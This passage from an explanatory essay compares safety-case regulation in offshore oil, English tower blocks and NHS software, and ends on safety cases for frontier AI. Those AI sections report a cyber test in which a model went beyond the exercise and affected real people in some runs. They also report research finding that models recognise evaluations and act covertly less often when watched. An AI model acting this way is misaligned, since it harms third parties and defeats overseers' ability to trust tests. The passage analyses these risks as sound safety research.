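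British offshore cases are a harder test, because HSE is an independent regulator with specialist staff. Much of their excessive length comes from what the regulator asks for, so it cannot be due to a lack of outside challenge. The military experience after 2009 also counts against the defence of safety cases, because the ministry still produced many weak cases despite having a detailed account of what had gone wrong and a new regulator to put it right.

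Supporters of detailed rules can make the same excuse. Piper Alpha had a permit procedure that would have worked if people had followed it. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases, accept that confirmation bias is a credible objection and that good evidence of the benefits is missing, but note that people could question other safety activities in the same way. A fair test would compare safety cases with detailed rules as ordinary regulators run them, including the badly run examples of both.

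## Why has the United States not adopted safety cases?

The United States still regulated offshore oil mainly through detailed rules in April 2010, when gas from a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and killed 11 workers. President Obama appointed a commission to investigate. Its main recommendation on regulation was to strengthen the detailed rules, especially on well design, and add a "risk-based performance approach" for each facility, similar to the North Sea safety case. The Center for Progressive Reform quotes this recommendation in a critical response, *Deepwater Horizon Spill Commission Waivers on Self-Regulation*.

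In August 2012 a corroded pipe ruptured at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, and the resulting fire sent smoke over the surrounding towns. About 15,000 people sought medical treatment. The Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates such accidents but cannot make rules, recommended safety cases for California's refineries in a 2013 draft report. Its members disagreed about the idea, and in January 2014 they voted two to one to postpone a decision.

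The federal government and California both tightened their rules on how companies manage hazards, but neither adopted safety cases, so companies still did not have to convince a regulator that they could operate safely before they started.

### Management systems without acceptance

Since 1992 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, has required refineries and chemical plants to follow its process safety management standard. A company must identify, evaluate and control the hazards of each process. In October 2010 the Interior Department issued a similar rule for offshore oil and gas companies, which required them to run a safety and environmental management system (SEMS) based on a standard written by the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association.

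Hopkins compared these rules with his five features of a safety case regime and concluded that the United States had two of them:

| Feature | Refineries and chemical plants | Offshore oil and gas |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard management | Yes, through process hazard analysis | Yes, in less detail |
| Workforce involvement | Yes, workers must have a say in the hazard analysis | Developing, with a duty to consult workers from June 2013 |
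| Making the case to a regulator | No | No |
| Competent, independent and well-resourced regulator | No | No |
| General duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable | No, only a narrower duty | No, only a different duty that nobody enforced |

James Watson, director of the new offshore regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), said in 2012 that "we will do very few audits ourselves". He argued that companies that relied on the government would not take charge of their own safety. British regulators also want companies to take charge, but they still read the safety case and check the platform.

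### The general duty clause and BP's relief valves

Section 5(a)(1) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to remove any recognised hazard that is already killing or seriously injuring their employees, or is "likely" to do so. This clause is hard to use at a refinery because one missing safeguard seldom makes a disaster likely. OSHA therefore relies heavily on section 5(a)(2), which requires employers to obey its specific standards, but a company can then dispute whether a standard applies.

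BP did so after an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. OSHA had already fined the company $21 million, and in 2009 it proposed another $87 million because BP had not made certain safety improvements. Part of the dispute concerned relief valves, which release gas or liquid before the pressure can burst the equipment. OSHA said BP's existing valves had to meet the American Petroleum Institute's recommended practice for valve performance, because this was generally accepted good engineering practice.

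BP agreed to apply the recommended practice to new valves only. It argued that recommended practices were not mandatory, and that this one could not be generally accepted because existing valves at most American refineries did not meet it. BP eventually settled most of the case, paying $50.6 million in 2010 and about $13 million in 2012.

Under the British duty, these arguments would have helped BP much less, because following industry practice is not a complete defence. BP would have had to show that upgrading the old valves failed the cost test. It might have succeeded for some valves, but the argument would have been about danger and cost.

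Offshore, the problem is almost the reverse. Hopkins (2015), in *The Need for a General Duty of Care*, notes that the law on offshore leases requires companies to keep workplaces "free from recognized hazards", without the word "likely". Read literally, no drilling rig could comply, since a blowout is a recognised hazard of drilling. Hopkins called the provision a dead letter and found no suggestion that BP should be prosecuted under it after Deepwater Horizon. He wondered whether BSEE could issue a regulation, without going through Congress, that created a duty to reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable. That would be riskier for the agency now, because in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes.

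### California's refinery rule

California approved its own process safety rule for refineries in 2017. The head of the state's industrial relations department called it "the most protective regulation in the nation" for refinery workers and their neighbours, according to ISHN's *Cal/OSHA OKs tough new refinery safety regulation*. The rule required companies to look for ways to eliminate a hazard before turning to ways to manage it. Inside Climate News' *‘Secret Deal’ in California Would Weaken Regulations for Oil Refineries* reports that it also gave workers unprecedented power to halt operations they thought unsafe.

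In 2019 the Western States Petroleum Association, which represents the refiners, challenged the rule in two lawsuits. According to a California Legislature bill analysis, the state settled in 2024 and agreed to propose and support amendments to the rule's requirements for analysing ways to control hazards and for involving workers. The amendments would also redefine "employee representative", "highly hazardous material" and "major change". The last two definitions determine which substances and modifications a company has to analyse.

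The state says the changes clarify the rule and make it easier to comply with (California Department of Industrial Relations, *Notice of Public Hearing*). The BlueGreen Alliance (2025), a coalition of unions and environmental groups, objected that the changes would weaken the rule in four significant ways, and said the state had painstakingly negotiated the original protections with the same association. The state held a public hearing on 15 January 2026. Its rulemaking page lists the hearing but no effective date (California Department of Industrial Relations, *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries*, 2025).

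### Steinzor's case against importing the model

Some of the strongest opposition to safety cases came from people who wanted tougher regulation. Rena Steinzor, a law professor at the University of Maryland and then president of the Center for Progressive Reform, thought they would leave too much to the oil companies (Steinzor (2011), in *Lessons from the North Sea*).

Steinzor's first objection is secrecy. In Britain, only the company, its consultants, the regulator and sometimes a worker representative may see a complete offshore safety case. American pollution permits are public, and she wanted safety documents to be open to government auditors, campaign groups, insurers and investors. Secrecy also prevents researchers from checking whether safety cases have any effect offshore.

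Hopkins does not address the secrecy objection, although he answers several other American objections without naming Steinzor. But none of his five features of a safety case regime requires secrecy. The American nuclear regulator already examines a safety analysis before it licenses a reactor, and it publishes licence applications with sensitive material removed. Congress could have applied the same approach to oil companies.

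Steinzor also objects to letting companies calculate their own risks. When American agencies write a rule for a whole industry, they usually analyze the risks themselves and publish the analysis for comment. In Britain, the operator or its consultants analyze the risks of a single platform. Steinzor doubts that calculations by specialists far from the rig affect how crews maintain and use the equipment.

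She also thinks the British numbers are too lax. HSE's upper limit for a worker's risk of death is 1 in 1,000 a year, whereas the US Supreme Court suggested in a 1980 case about benzene that a 1 in 1,000 risk might well be significant enough to reduce. The gap is wider than she suggests, because OSHA calculates such risks over a 45-year working life. A worker at the British limit for that long would have about a 4% chance of being killed.

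But operators must reduce the risk below the limit wherever that is reasonably practicable. Oil & Gas UK puts the risk on typical platforms at 2 or 3 in 10,000 a year, which is about 1% over 45 years. OSHA estimated roughly the same risk for workers exposed to benzene at OSHA's legal limit, though it called that risk significant.

Steinzor's comparison of British and American spending is wrong. She writes that British operators need to spend no more than £1 million (about $1.58 million at the time) to save a life, while the US Environmental Protection Agency valued a life at $8.8 million. But earlier in the same article, she reports that Britain generally multiplies its figure by six, which raises it to about $9.5 million, slightly more than the American figure.

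Hopkins replies that HSE has moved away from such calculations towards good practice, so companies cannot simply choose how much risk to impose on their workers. He adds that Americans wrongly assume a safety case regime abandons detailed rules. The presidential commission had proposed using both.

### Too few inspectors

Steinzor's most practical objection is that the American regulator had 55 inspectors for about 3,500 offshore facilities. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. looks to British model to improve offshore drilling safety* (2010) reports a similar ratio of one inspector for every 56 installations in the United States, compared with one for every three in Britain. The United States would have needed about 1,170 inspectors to match Britain's ratio. It needed fewer than that because many of the Gulf's structures are small and have nobody living on board, but even a quarter of that number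 would have meant a fivefold increase. Steinzor correctly predicted that Congress would not soon pay for a large expansion.

Hopkins agrees with Steinzor that a safety case regime needs many well-paid experts, but he sees this as a reason to build a better regulator rather than choose another system. Steinzor's alternative would require companies to install the best available fail-safe technology and train workers to use it, but it would also need inspectors to check that the technology works.

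She doubts that even Britain's larger regulator kept platforms in good condition. HSE inspected about 100 installations between 2004 and 2007 and found the physical plant in poor condition at more than half. The ventilation systems that should seal a refuge against smoke and gas failed to some degree in 64% of tests. Many companies had copied vague performance standards from one platform to another.

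These results are damaging, because every one of those installations should have had an accepted safety case. Paterson (2011), in *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore*, argues that they reveal faults to correct in a basically sound system, but he also warns against copying the whole British regime elsewhere. HSE did at least find the faults, and leaks were falling while it inspected. An American regulator with one inspector for every 63 facilities would have struggled to run a similar campaign.

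Steinzor also compares injury figures that drilling contractors reported voluntarily. In 2009, the rate of injuries that kept people off work was higher in European waters (0.30) than in American waters (0.20). But the same figures show five deaths in American waters and one in European waters from 2007 to 2009, for similar hours of work, which fits the commission's finding that American waters were deadlier. Steinzor concedes that ordinary injuries are a poor guide to the risk of a disaster.

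### Whether a safety culture travels

Supporters say that safety cases build a safety culture. Steinzor asks why, in that case, BP did so badly in the Gulf after decades in the North Sea. She blames cost-cutting that BP's London headquarters imposed on its operations abroad. But she also quotes an independent panel on the Texas City explosion, which found that BP had given its American refinery managers a great deal of discretion without making clear what it expected of them on safety. If so, American rules may have influenced those managers more than anything BP had learned in Britain. On either account, BP's British experience was not enough to protect its American workers.

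The regulator was also too close to the industry. Before the disaster, the Minerals Management Service regulated the safety of drilling while promoting it and collecting the government's revenue from it. Some of its staff had accepted meals, gifts and sporting trips from the industry. BP's spill plan for the Gulf discussed effects on walruses, which do not live there, and listed a man who had died as an expert to call. A safety case that poor would have been useless unless the regulator had read it critically and sent it back.

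Steinzor put her hopes in lawsuits and criminal charges, including charges against senior managers. BP pleaded guilty in 2012 to manslaughter over the 11 deaths on the Deepwater Horizon and agreed to pay $4 billion in criminal penalties. Large penalties should make companies more careful, but they have less effect on managers who think a disaster is unlikely, as Occidental's did before Piper Alpha.

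### Congress and cost-benefit review

In 2010 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required a safety case with each new application for an offshore drilling lease, but it never became law. Hopkins thinks parts of a safety case regime would probably need legislation, and that industry opponents can block such legislation far more easily in Congress than in a parliament like Australia's, where the government usually controls the lower house.

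A new regulation also needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's staff, which expects agencies to show that the benefits outweigh the costs. This is very hard for rules meant to prevent rare disasters. Suppose a rule costs $500 million a year and a major blowout costs $50 billion. The rule pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a blowout from 3% to 2%. Over 50 years, that would reduce the expected number of blowouts from 1.5 to 1, a difference too small for any agency to demonstrate from accident records. Hopkins notes that the office prefers numbers but will sometimes accept an argument without them.

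HSE's forecast for the British regulations also depended on more than preventing disasters. But the government had already accepted Cullen's recommendations, so it did not need the forecast to justify safety cases.

### Offshore rules in 2026

American offshore regulation has since moved further from the British model. In May 2010 the interior secretary ordered the Minerals Management Service split up, which eventually left leasing with one bureau and safety with BSEE. In July 2026 the department merged these two bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). The merger reverses the kind of separation between safety and oil development that Cullen had recommended for Britain. The Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* gives better safety, oversight and efficiency as the reasons,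 but former investigators of the pre-blowout system warned that the merger could weaken oversight.

The detailed rules have not been stable either. The government issued a rule on controlling wells in 2016, relaxed it in 2019 and tightened it again in 2023. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker* cites reports that officials had granted 1,700 waivers from the 2016 version by the time they relaxed it. In February 2026 the safety bureau (BSEE) proposed another revision, *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf*, following an order from President Trump to promote energy production.

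SEMS remains the closest American equivalent of an offshore safety case. BSEE's *2025 Regulatory Agenda Table* (2025) includes a plan to adopt a newer edition of the industry standard, change the audit requirements and cover the cybersecurity of control systems.

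## What happened when Britain applied the model to tall buildings and health software?

On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire in Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London, spread to the building's combustible cladding and killed 72 people. The government asked Judith Hackitt, a chemical engineer and former chair of HSE, to review the rules on building and fire safety. She found that people in the industry did not know the regulations or did not care about them, that responsibilities were unclear, and that regulators had too little power. *Building a Safer Future* (Hackitt, 2018) proposed that whoever runs a tall residential building should have to make a safety case to a regulator, much as an oil company does for a platform.

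The Building Safety Act 2022 put this into law for England and created the Building Safety Regulator, at first as part of HSE. The duty fell on thousands of councils, housing associations, companies and groups of residents, most of which had probably never written a safety case.

### What a building's owner has to show

The Act calls the duty holder an accountable person, usually the landlord or management company that has to repair the shared parts of the building. If a building has several, the one responsible for the structure and exterior is the principal accountable person and writes the safety case report. According to the official guidance, *Preparing a safety case report*, the duty applies to buildings at least 18 metres or seven storeys high that contain at least two homes.

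The report covers two hazards: the spread of fire or smoke, and structural failure. Fire was the obvious hazard after Grenfell, but towers can also collapse. In 1968 a gas explosion in one flat at Ronan Point, a new east London tower made of large concrete panels, brought down a corner of the building and killed four people. Some towers of this type still have a gas supply.

*Part 4 Higher-risk buildings* of the Act requires the report to contain the accountable persons' risk assessments and "a brief description" of the steps they have taken. They must take "all reasonable steps" to prevent a fire from spreading or the structure from failing, and to limit the harm if either happens. There is far less case law on "all reasonable steps" than on the "reasonably practicable" test that offshore operators must meet.

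The owner has to explain what would stop a fire spreading from a tenth-floor flat, such as solid walls and self-closing doors, how they know that the doors still close, and how people would get out if these barriers failed. The reasoning is the same as for a gas riser on a platform, but the job is much smaller. Philip White, who headed the regulator until August 2025, said in the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025) that owners needed only a practical account of how they manage fire and structural safety from day to day, not a shiny document.

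People already live in these buildings, so the regulator cannot withhold permission to start, as HSE does offshore. Instead it directs the principal accountable person to apply for a building assessment certificate. According to *Building Assessment Certificate*, a consultation by the housing ministry (then DLUHC), the regulator issues one only if it is satisfied that the accountable persons are complying with their duties at that time. Besides the safety case, it checks that they have a system for reporting dangerous incidents and a strategy for involving residents. If it refuses, it tells the owner what is wrong and can order improvements, but residents normally stay.

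White said the regulator had refused certificates because the strategy did not really engage residents. A panel of residents also advises the regulator. Like offshore workers, residents notice things that managers miss, such as a fire door that no longer shuts. But residents may have to pay for part of the safety work, which gives some of them a reason not to report an expensive fault.

### Why most applications failed

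The Building Safety Regulator reported in written evidence to Parliament that owners had registered 13,075 buildings by 29 August 2025. It had begun calling buildings in for assessment in spring 2024 and aimed to reach all of them within five years. It started with those it thought most dangerous, judging by height, number of flats, cladding and type of construction, and issued its first decisions in January 2025.

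The July totals below come from Inside Housing's *Building Safety Regulator rejects nearly 75% of cases in early figures*. The December totals come from a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Buildings* (2025), which reproduces the parliamentary record.

| Total up to | Decisions | Approved | Refused | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 July 2025 | 170 | 45 | 125 | 74% |
| 29 August 2025 | 346 | 78 | 268 | 77% |
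| 1 December 2025 | 614 | 166 | 448 | 73% |

In the first half of 2026 the regulator refused 66%, according to Fire Safety Matters' *BSR to introduce “more proportionate approach” for HRB assessments* (2026).

Chris Griffin-McTiernan, the regulator's deputy director of operations, told the Lords committee that in most of these cases the owner had not done the right structural assessment. The refusals therefore do not mean that most of the buildings were about to burn or fall down. A few safety cases never mentioned structural failure, and some owners assumed that their existing fire risk assessment was enough. The documents ranged from two and a half pages to 732, although an adviser at the regulator thought 30 to 40 was about right. The regulator also found that owners often described their procedures without showing that those procedures managed the danger, which is the paper safety that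 Haddon-Cave found in the Nimrod case.

The new regulator was clearly more willing to refuse than HSE had been offshore. It also says the process uncovered serious deficiencies in a number of buildings, which several agencies then had to deal with. The regulator has an interest in making this claim and gave no figure, but owners who had never considered structural failure did learn that they had to consider it.

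The regulator could not keep up. Between 29 August and 1 December 2025 it decided 268 applications, or about 87 a month. At that rate the remaining 12,461 buildings would take about 12 years, not counting repeat applications from owners it had refused. Another 1,224 applications were already waiting in December, and by July 2026 assessments were taking twice as long as the regulator had expected. The average charge for a decision was £23,084, or about £460 per flat in a block of 50 if the owner passes it on.

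In July 2026 the regulator changed its approach, saying it would work through the applications it already had and call in new ones only when necessary until it had a better process. It would focus at first on organisations that run many towers, and give volunteers who manage their own block more time to prepare. Focusing on organisations makes sense because a landlord that has neglected structural risk in one tower has probably neglected it in the others. White had wanted the power to serve one notice covering all of a landlord's buildings.

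Owners still have to write safety cases, but some may now wait years before anyone outside reads them. If Wilkinson and HSE are right that operators prepare more carefully when they expect an expert reader, those cases will be worse.

### Approvals for building work

Much of the public criticism of the regulator concerns a building approval known as gateway 2, which is separate from its decisions on safety cases. Since October 2023 the regulator has had to approve the design of every new tower, and most building work on existing ones, before construction starts. At this stage it checks whether the design complies with building regulations.

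The regulator has 12 weeks to decide on a new building, but for a long time it took far longer. It assessed each application with a team drawn from several organisations, and just setting up the team took six weeks. It also inherited 50 projects, some already built, after two private building control firms stopped providing the service, and it received none of their records. According to the Fire Protection Association's *Lords committee reports BSR inquiry findings*, the Lords committee called the delays "unacceptable" in December 2025.

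Performance then improved a great deal. Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026) shows that the regulator approved 92% of the 403 applications it decided in the 12 weeks to 1 November 2026. The median time was 20 weeks for new buildings and 32 weeks for repairs such as replacing cladding. The time for repairs matters more for safety, because people live behind dangerous cladding while the owner waits for permission to remove it.

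HSE also advises on fire safety at the earlier planning stage, where it objected to 57% of applications in 2022 and 17% in 2024. Some of the fall came from developers considering fire safety earlier. But the regulator says new guidance calling for a second staircase in tall blocks had a "profound effect", because most of the early objections were to designs with a single staircase. A second staircase is a simple precaution that makes sense for a whole class of structures. Blocks of flats resemble one another more than oil platforms do, so regulators can rely more on detailed rules for them.

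### The regulator leaves HSE

On 27 January 2026 the regulator became a separate body under the housing ministry (MHCLG), as a minister told MPs in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 23rd February 2026* (2026). The government plans to use it as the basis for a single regulator for the whole construction industry, according to MHCLG's *Progress report September 2026* (2026).

The regulator had relied on HSE for finance, lawyers, communications and computer systems, and White warned the Lords that the move would be disruptive. He supported a single regulator but questioned the timing. The move also brings safety closer to the ministry that has to meet the government's target of 1.5 million new homes, whereas Cullen had taken offshore safety away from a department that promoted oil production. The building regulator is at arm's length from its ministry, which offers some protection, but ministers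 who want homes quickly will be tempted to judge it mainly on speed.

### Safety cases for NHS software

The National Health Service (NHS) in England began using safety cases for software in 2009, well before Grenfell. Someone could die, for example, if a doctor using a hospital's prescribing program picks the wrong patient from a list, or if the program loses an allergy record when it copies data from an older system.

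Two standards divide the work of preventing this. Under DCB0129, the manufacturer looks for ways its product could harm patients, lists them in a hazard log with the measures that control them, and argues in a clinical safety case report that the product is safe enough. Under DCB0160, the hospital or other care provider does the same for how its staff will use the product. For example, the manufacturer might add a warning that appears when a doctor prescribes a drug to a patient who is allergic to it. The hospital then has to check that its old allergy records have reached the new system, and that nurses know what to do when the computers fail. Each side appoints a clinical safety officer to oversee the work.

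An offshore operator controls both the equipment and the people who use it. With health software, neither the manufacturer nor the hospital knows enough to make the whole safety argument, so the hospital depends on what the manufacturer tells it. The same difficulty arises with any general-purpose product, including frontier AI.

The Health Foundation, a British charity, looked at whether healthcare should use safety cases more widely. Its 2012 review, *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare*, examined how other safety-critical industries used them and what healthcare would need in place first. In a 2016 paper, Mark Sujan and colleagues argued that healthcare organisations might do best to use safety cases to set out their own risks, rather than to prove to a regulator that those risks were acceptable. They thought safety management was less mature in healthcare than in the industries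 that already wrote safety cases, and they took seriously the criticism that safety cases encourage box-ticking.

### Who checks the clinical safety cases?

NHS England, the body that runs the health service, publishes the standards. Health and care bodies only have to "have regard to" the current versions, which date from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Its guide for software developers, *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, overstates this duty by describing the standards as "legally required". Later changes in the law allow a stricter duty to comply, from July 2025 for health and care bodies and from February 2026 for software suppliers. NHS England expects to use these powers when it revises the standards.

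In most cases nobody outside the manufacturer and the hospital has to accept the safety case. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* describes one exception, a route for approving suppliers' products in which a central safety group reviews the safety case report and hazard log before it authorises release. This is close to how offshore safety cases are accepted, but a hospital can buy software in other ways.

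NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers between January and July 2025. All of them wanted the requirements to stay compulsory and consistently found enforcement insufficient. They asked for better tracking of who complied, clearer consequences for those who did not, and a link to existing inspections. Mediformatica's *DCB0160 standard* reports that in January 2025 a council of clinical safety officers warned that hospitals' past failure to follow the standards could endanger patients.

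Safety officers know the problem first-hand, but their jobs also depend on the standards, and none of this shows how many products in use lack a proper safety case. One clear effect of the standards is that thousands of people have trained as clinical safety officers, so the NHS has built up much of the expertise that tower block owners lacked.

### AI tools in hospitals

NHS England began reviewing the standards in December 2024, partly because of AI. It accepts that they do not deal adequately with machine learning or with "ambient voice" tools, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap* (2025), an article on the website of the charity Patient Safety Learning, explains that the standards were written for predictable software with fixed logic.

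A tester can check a conventional prescribing program by entering an allergy and a drug that could trigger it, then seeing whether a warning appears. A note-writing tool may record an allergy correctly in one consultation and leave it out of the next. The hospital therefore needs to know how often the tool makes mistakes, with which accents and in which kinds of consultation, and how often doctors notice. If the supplier changes the underlying model, those figures may no longer apply, and the safety case describes the previous version.

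A hospital can deal with some of this under the current standards, for example by checking a sample of notes every month and reopening the safety case each time the model changes. But the focus groups wanted stronger monitoring after a product goes into use, and named AI governance as a critical gap. The consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026. Until new versions appear, hospitals have to adapt the 2018 rules themselves.

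### How the two compare with offshore oil

| | Offshore oil | Tall residential buildings | Health software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise of the duty holder | Usually high, with engineers on the staff | Ranges from large landlords to volunteers | Trained safety officers, but hospitals depend on suppliers |
| Knowledge of the hazards | Detailed, though estimates for rare accidents are uncertain | Fire well understood, but records of old structures often missing | Depends on how staff use the product, and less certain for AI |
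| Sites for each member of the regulator's staff | About 1.6 around 2009 | At least 33 in 2025 | No regulator routinely assesses the cases |
| Outside acceptance | Required before operation | Certificate, while people already live there | Only on some routes |

The figure for buildings divides the 13,075 on the register by the regulator's staff of nearly 400, including people at HSE who supported it. Many of them worked on approvals for new construction, so the real number of buildings per person was higher. A block of flats needs much less scrutiny than a platform, but HSE had about 20 times as many staff for each installation as there were for each building. Hiring more people is slow, and White told the Lords that the country did not have enough qualified building inspectors.

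The difference in expertise may be harder to overcome. Wilkinson's rule that the operator must write its own safety case works for an oil company with a fire engineer on its staff. Residents who volunteer to manage their own block have to hire a consultant, and may not be able to tell a good safety case from a bad one. The government had assumed that residents would run about 10% of the buildings, but the true figure was nearly 25%. Residents also cannot move an unsafe building elsewhere, as an owner can move a drilling rig.

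For these buildings, simple rules and a standard inspection might achieve more than asking each group of volunteers to write a safety case. Large landlords are better suited to safety cases because they can employ specialists and apply what they learn in one tower to many others.

Health software has the opposite weakness. People in the field know how to write a safety case, but often no outsider has to be convinced by it. The regulator can refuse a certificate if a tower block's owner overlooks structural failure, whereas a hospital that leaves a hazard out of its safety case may not find out until a patient is harmed.

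## Can a developer make a convincing safety case for frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) made the first detailed proposal for applying safety cases to them, in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*. They asked how a developer, the company that trains a model, could show that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage.

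"Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems" describes four kinds of argument. A developer can argue that the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards (inability). If the model could cause it, the developer can argue that the safeguards would stop it (control), or that the model would consistently behave well anyway (trustworthiness). The developer can also rely on the judgement of other AI systems that it has reason to trust (deference).

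Later that year, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) set out what a safety case would contain. Its scope covers the model, who can use it and what safeguards surround it. Its objective is the level of safety the developer has to reach. The developer then gives arguments for why the model reaches that level, and evidence to support them. Reviewers assume the model is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

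In the illustration, anyone with a free online account can use the model. The developer has to show that the yearly chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million. The case allows for a year of expected improvement in how people prompt and equip the model, and for a limited amount of extra training. Beyond either limit, the developer has to write a new case.

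Some developers already had safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and require extra precautions when a model exceeds them. Under Buhl and colleagues' proposal, a developer reporting that a model was below a threshold would also have to explain why that made the model safe enough.

### Could the model help a novice attack a power station?

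In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked through an inability argument about cyberattacks. They chose this kind of argument because it was the simplest and the one developers mostly relied on at the time. Four of the seven authors worked at Britain's AI Safety Institute, a government body now called the AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Step | Claim | Support |
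|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Separate claims about familiar and new kinds of attack |
| New attacks | The developer would notice and respond in time | Monitoring, a plan for revising the case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline |
| Familiar attacks | The model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in attacking critical infrastructure | Two sets of hacking exercises, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them |
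| Exercises | Non-experts using the model score below apprentices | Test results |
| Testing | The evaluators got the model to do its best | Records of the prompts, tools and extra training they tried |

In each exercise, the player has to break into a computer system and find a hidden string of characters. Suppose one set has 50 exercises. Non-experts solve 5 with only a search engine and 9 with the model, while apprentices solve 20. The model has helped the non-experts, but they still solve fewer exercises than the apprentices, so the developer concludes that this route to harm is of no concern.

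The developer first has to trust the figure of 20. If only a handful of apprentices took part, another group might have averaged 14 or 26. Volunteers may also try less hard than real attackers. The developer then has to assume that results from the exercises apply to power stations. A model might do badly on each exercise alone and still be useful to someone who combines its answers over several weeks. Goemans and colleagues add that evaluators under commercial pressure could choose exercises the model is bad at.

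The figure of 9 is uncertain too, because a model's score depends heavily on how people use it. Evaluators can try different prompts, connect the model to a web browser, or train it further on examples of the task. If someone later finds a better set-up and the same non-experts solve 22 exercises, the claim fails, even though the developer has not changed the model. The developer can guard against this by setting a stricter limit, for example 12 exercises instead of 20. But each reduction brings the limit closer to the current score of 9.

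The template tests only the easiest attacks, on the reasoning that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This inference would be sound for a person but is less reliable for AI models, which often fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks people find hard.

A developer cannot test in advance for new kinds of attack, so the argument depends on how the developer responds to them. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm could spread before anyone noticed it, and that a company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw its product.

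### The inability argument is running out

In June 2026 METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that had defeated every public model METR had evaluated before. METR (2026) still saw it misread subtle instructions and make poor choices in open-ended research, but could not put an upper limit on its abilities with those tasks. METR was interested in AI research rather than novice hackers, but an inability argument on any subject needs an upper limit. METR said that to find one by testing alone, it would have to write more hard tasks.

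Anthropic adds cyber safeguards to the models it releases generally, which suggests that it does not think a model's inability to cause serious harm is enough to make the safety case. A developer in that position has to argue that its safeguards work or that the model can be trusted, and both are harder to show than inability.

The cyber template also left out attacks by AI systems acting on their own, which it called "speculative at this stage". It concerned people who use a model to attack others. Less than two years later, AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. A developer could have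 followed the 2024 template in full without asking whether the model would do this.

### How a model differs from an oil platform

The operator of an offshore platform knows what equipment is on board, who works there and how far the gas riser is from the living quarters. A developer that offers a model to the public cannot draw up a comparable list of how it will be used. One customer might use the model to summarise a hospital's medical notes, and another to look for flaws in that hospital's network. If the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies.

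Offshore analysts also have failure records, so they know roughly how often risers break. Goemans and colleagues avoided a numerical limit on risk because they thought nobody could yet reliably evaluate a model against one. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit of one in ten million a year shows the difficulty. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the developer's argument is wrong, and that the yearly risk is one in 1,000 if it is. That doubt alone contributes a risk of one in 100,000, a hundred times the limit. The developer would have to be more than 99.99% sure of its argument to get below the limit.

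Offshore estimates can be just as uncertain, as the operator with the corroding caisson found, but that operator could shut down the platform and inspect the pipe. A developer who is unsure whether a model would misbehave has no equally direct way to check.

HSE settles most questions about an oil company's precautions by comparing them with good practice, but AI developers have very little established good practice to compare against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, thinks outside groups should put more effort into producing evidence and less into auditing safety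 cases, at least for now.

Developers also replace models quickly. METR published its evaluation of Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, of Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and of Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. If Anthropic had submitted a safety case for Mythos 5 in June and waited six months, as the operator of a new oil platform normally must, both successors would have appeared before the wait ended.

Outside evaluators have correspondingly little time. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten working days of access and relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. In November, METR (2026) published conclusions about Mythos 5.2 that dated from 23 September and concerned an early version of the model.

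Successive models often share much of their training, so a developer may be able to use the same safety argument for several of them. In 2025, Anthropic argued that one of its risk assessments also covered future models within a stated scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). This is a sensible way to save work, as long as the developer can tell when a new model falls outside that scope.

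### Models that recognise tests

An AI model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, whereas a shutdown valve closes at the same speed whether or not an inspector is timing it.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell tests from real use in a set of 1,000 prompts and transcripts. They reported that the best model did much better than chance, though not as well as people. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models not to act covertly against their instructions. The rate of covert actions fell from over 10% to under 1% in one model. But models acted covertly less often when they thought someone was testing them, so the researchers could not rule out that some of the improvement came from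 models recognising the tests.

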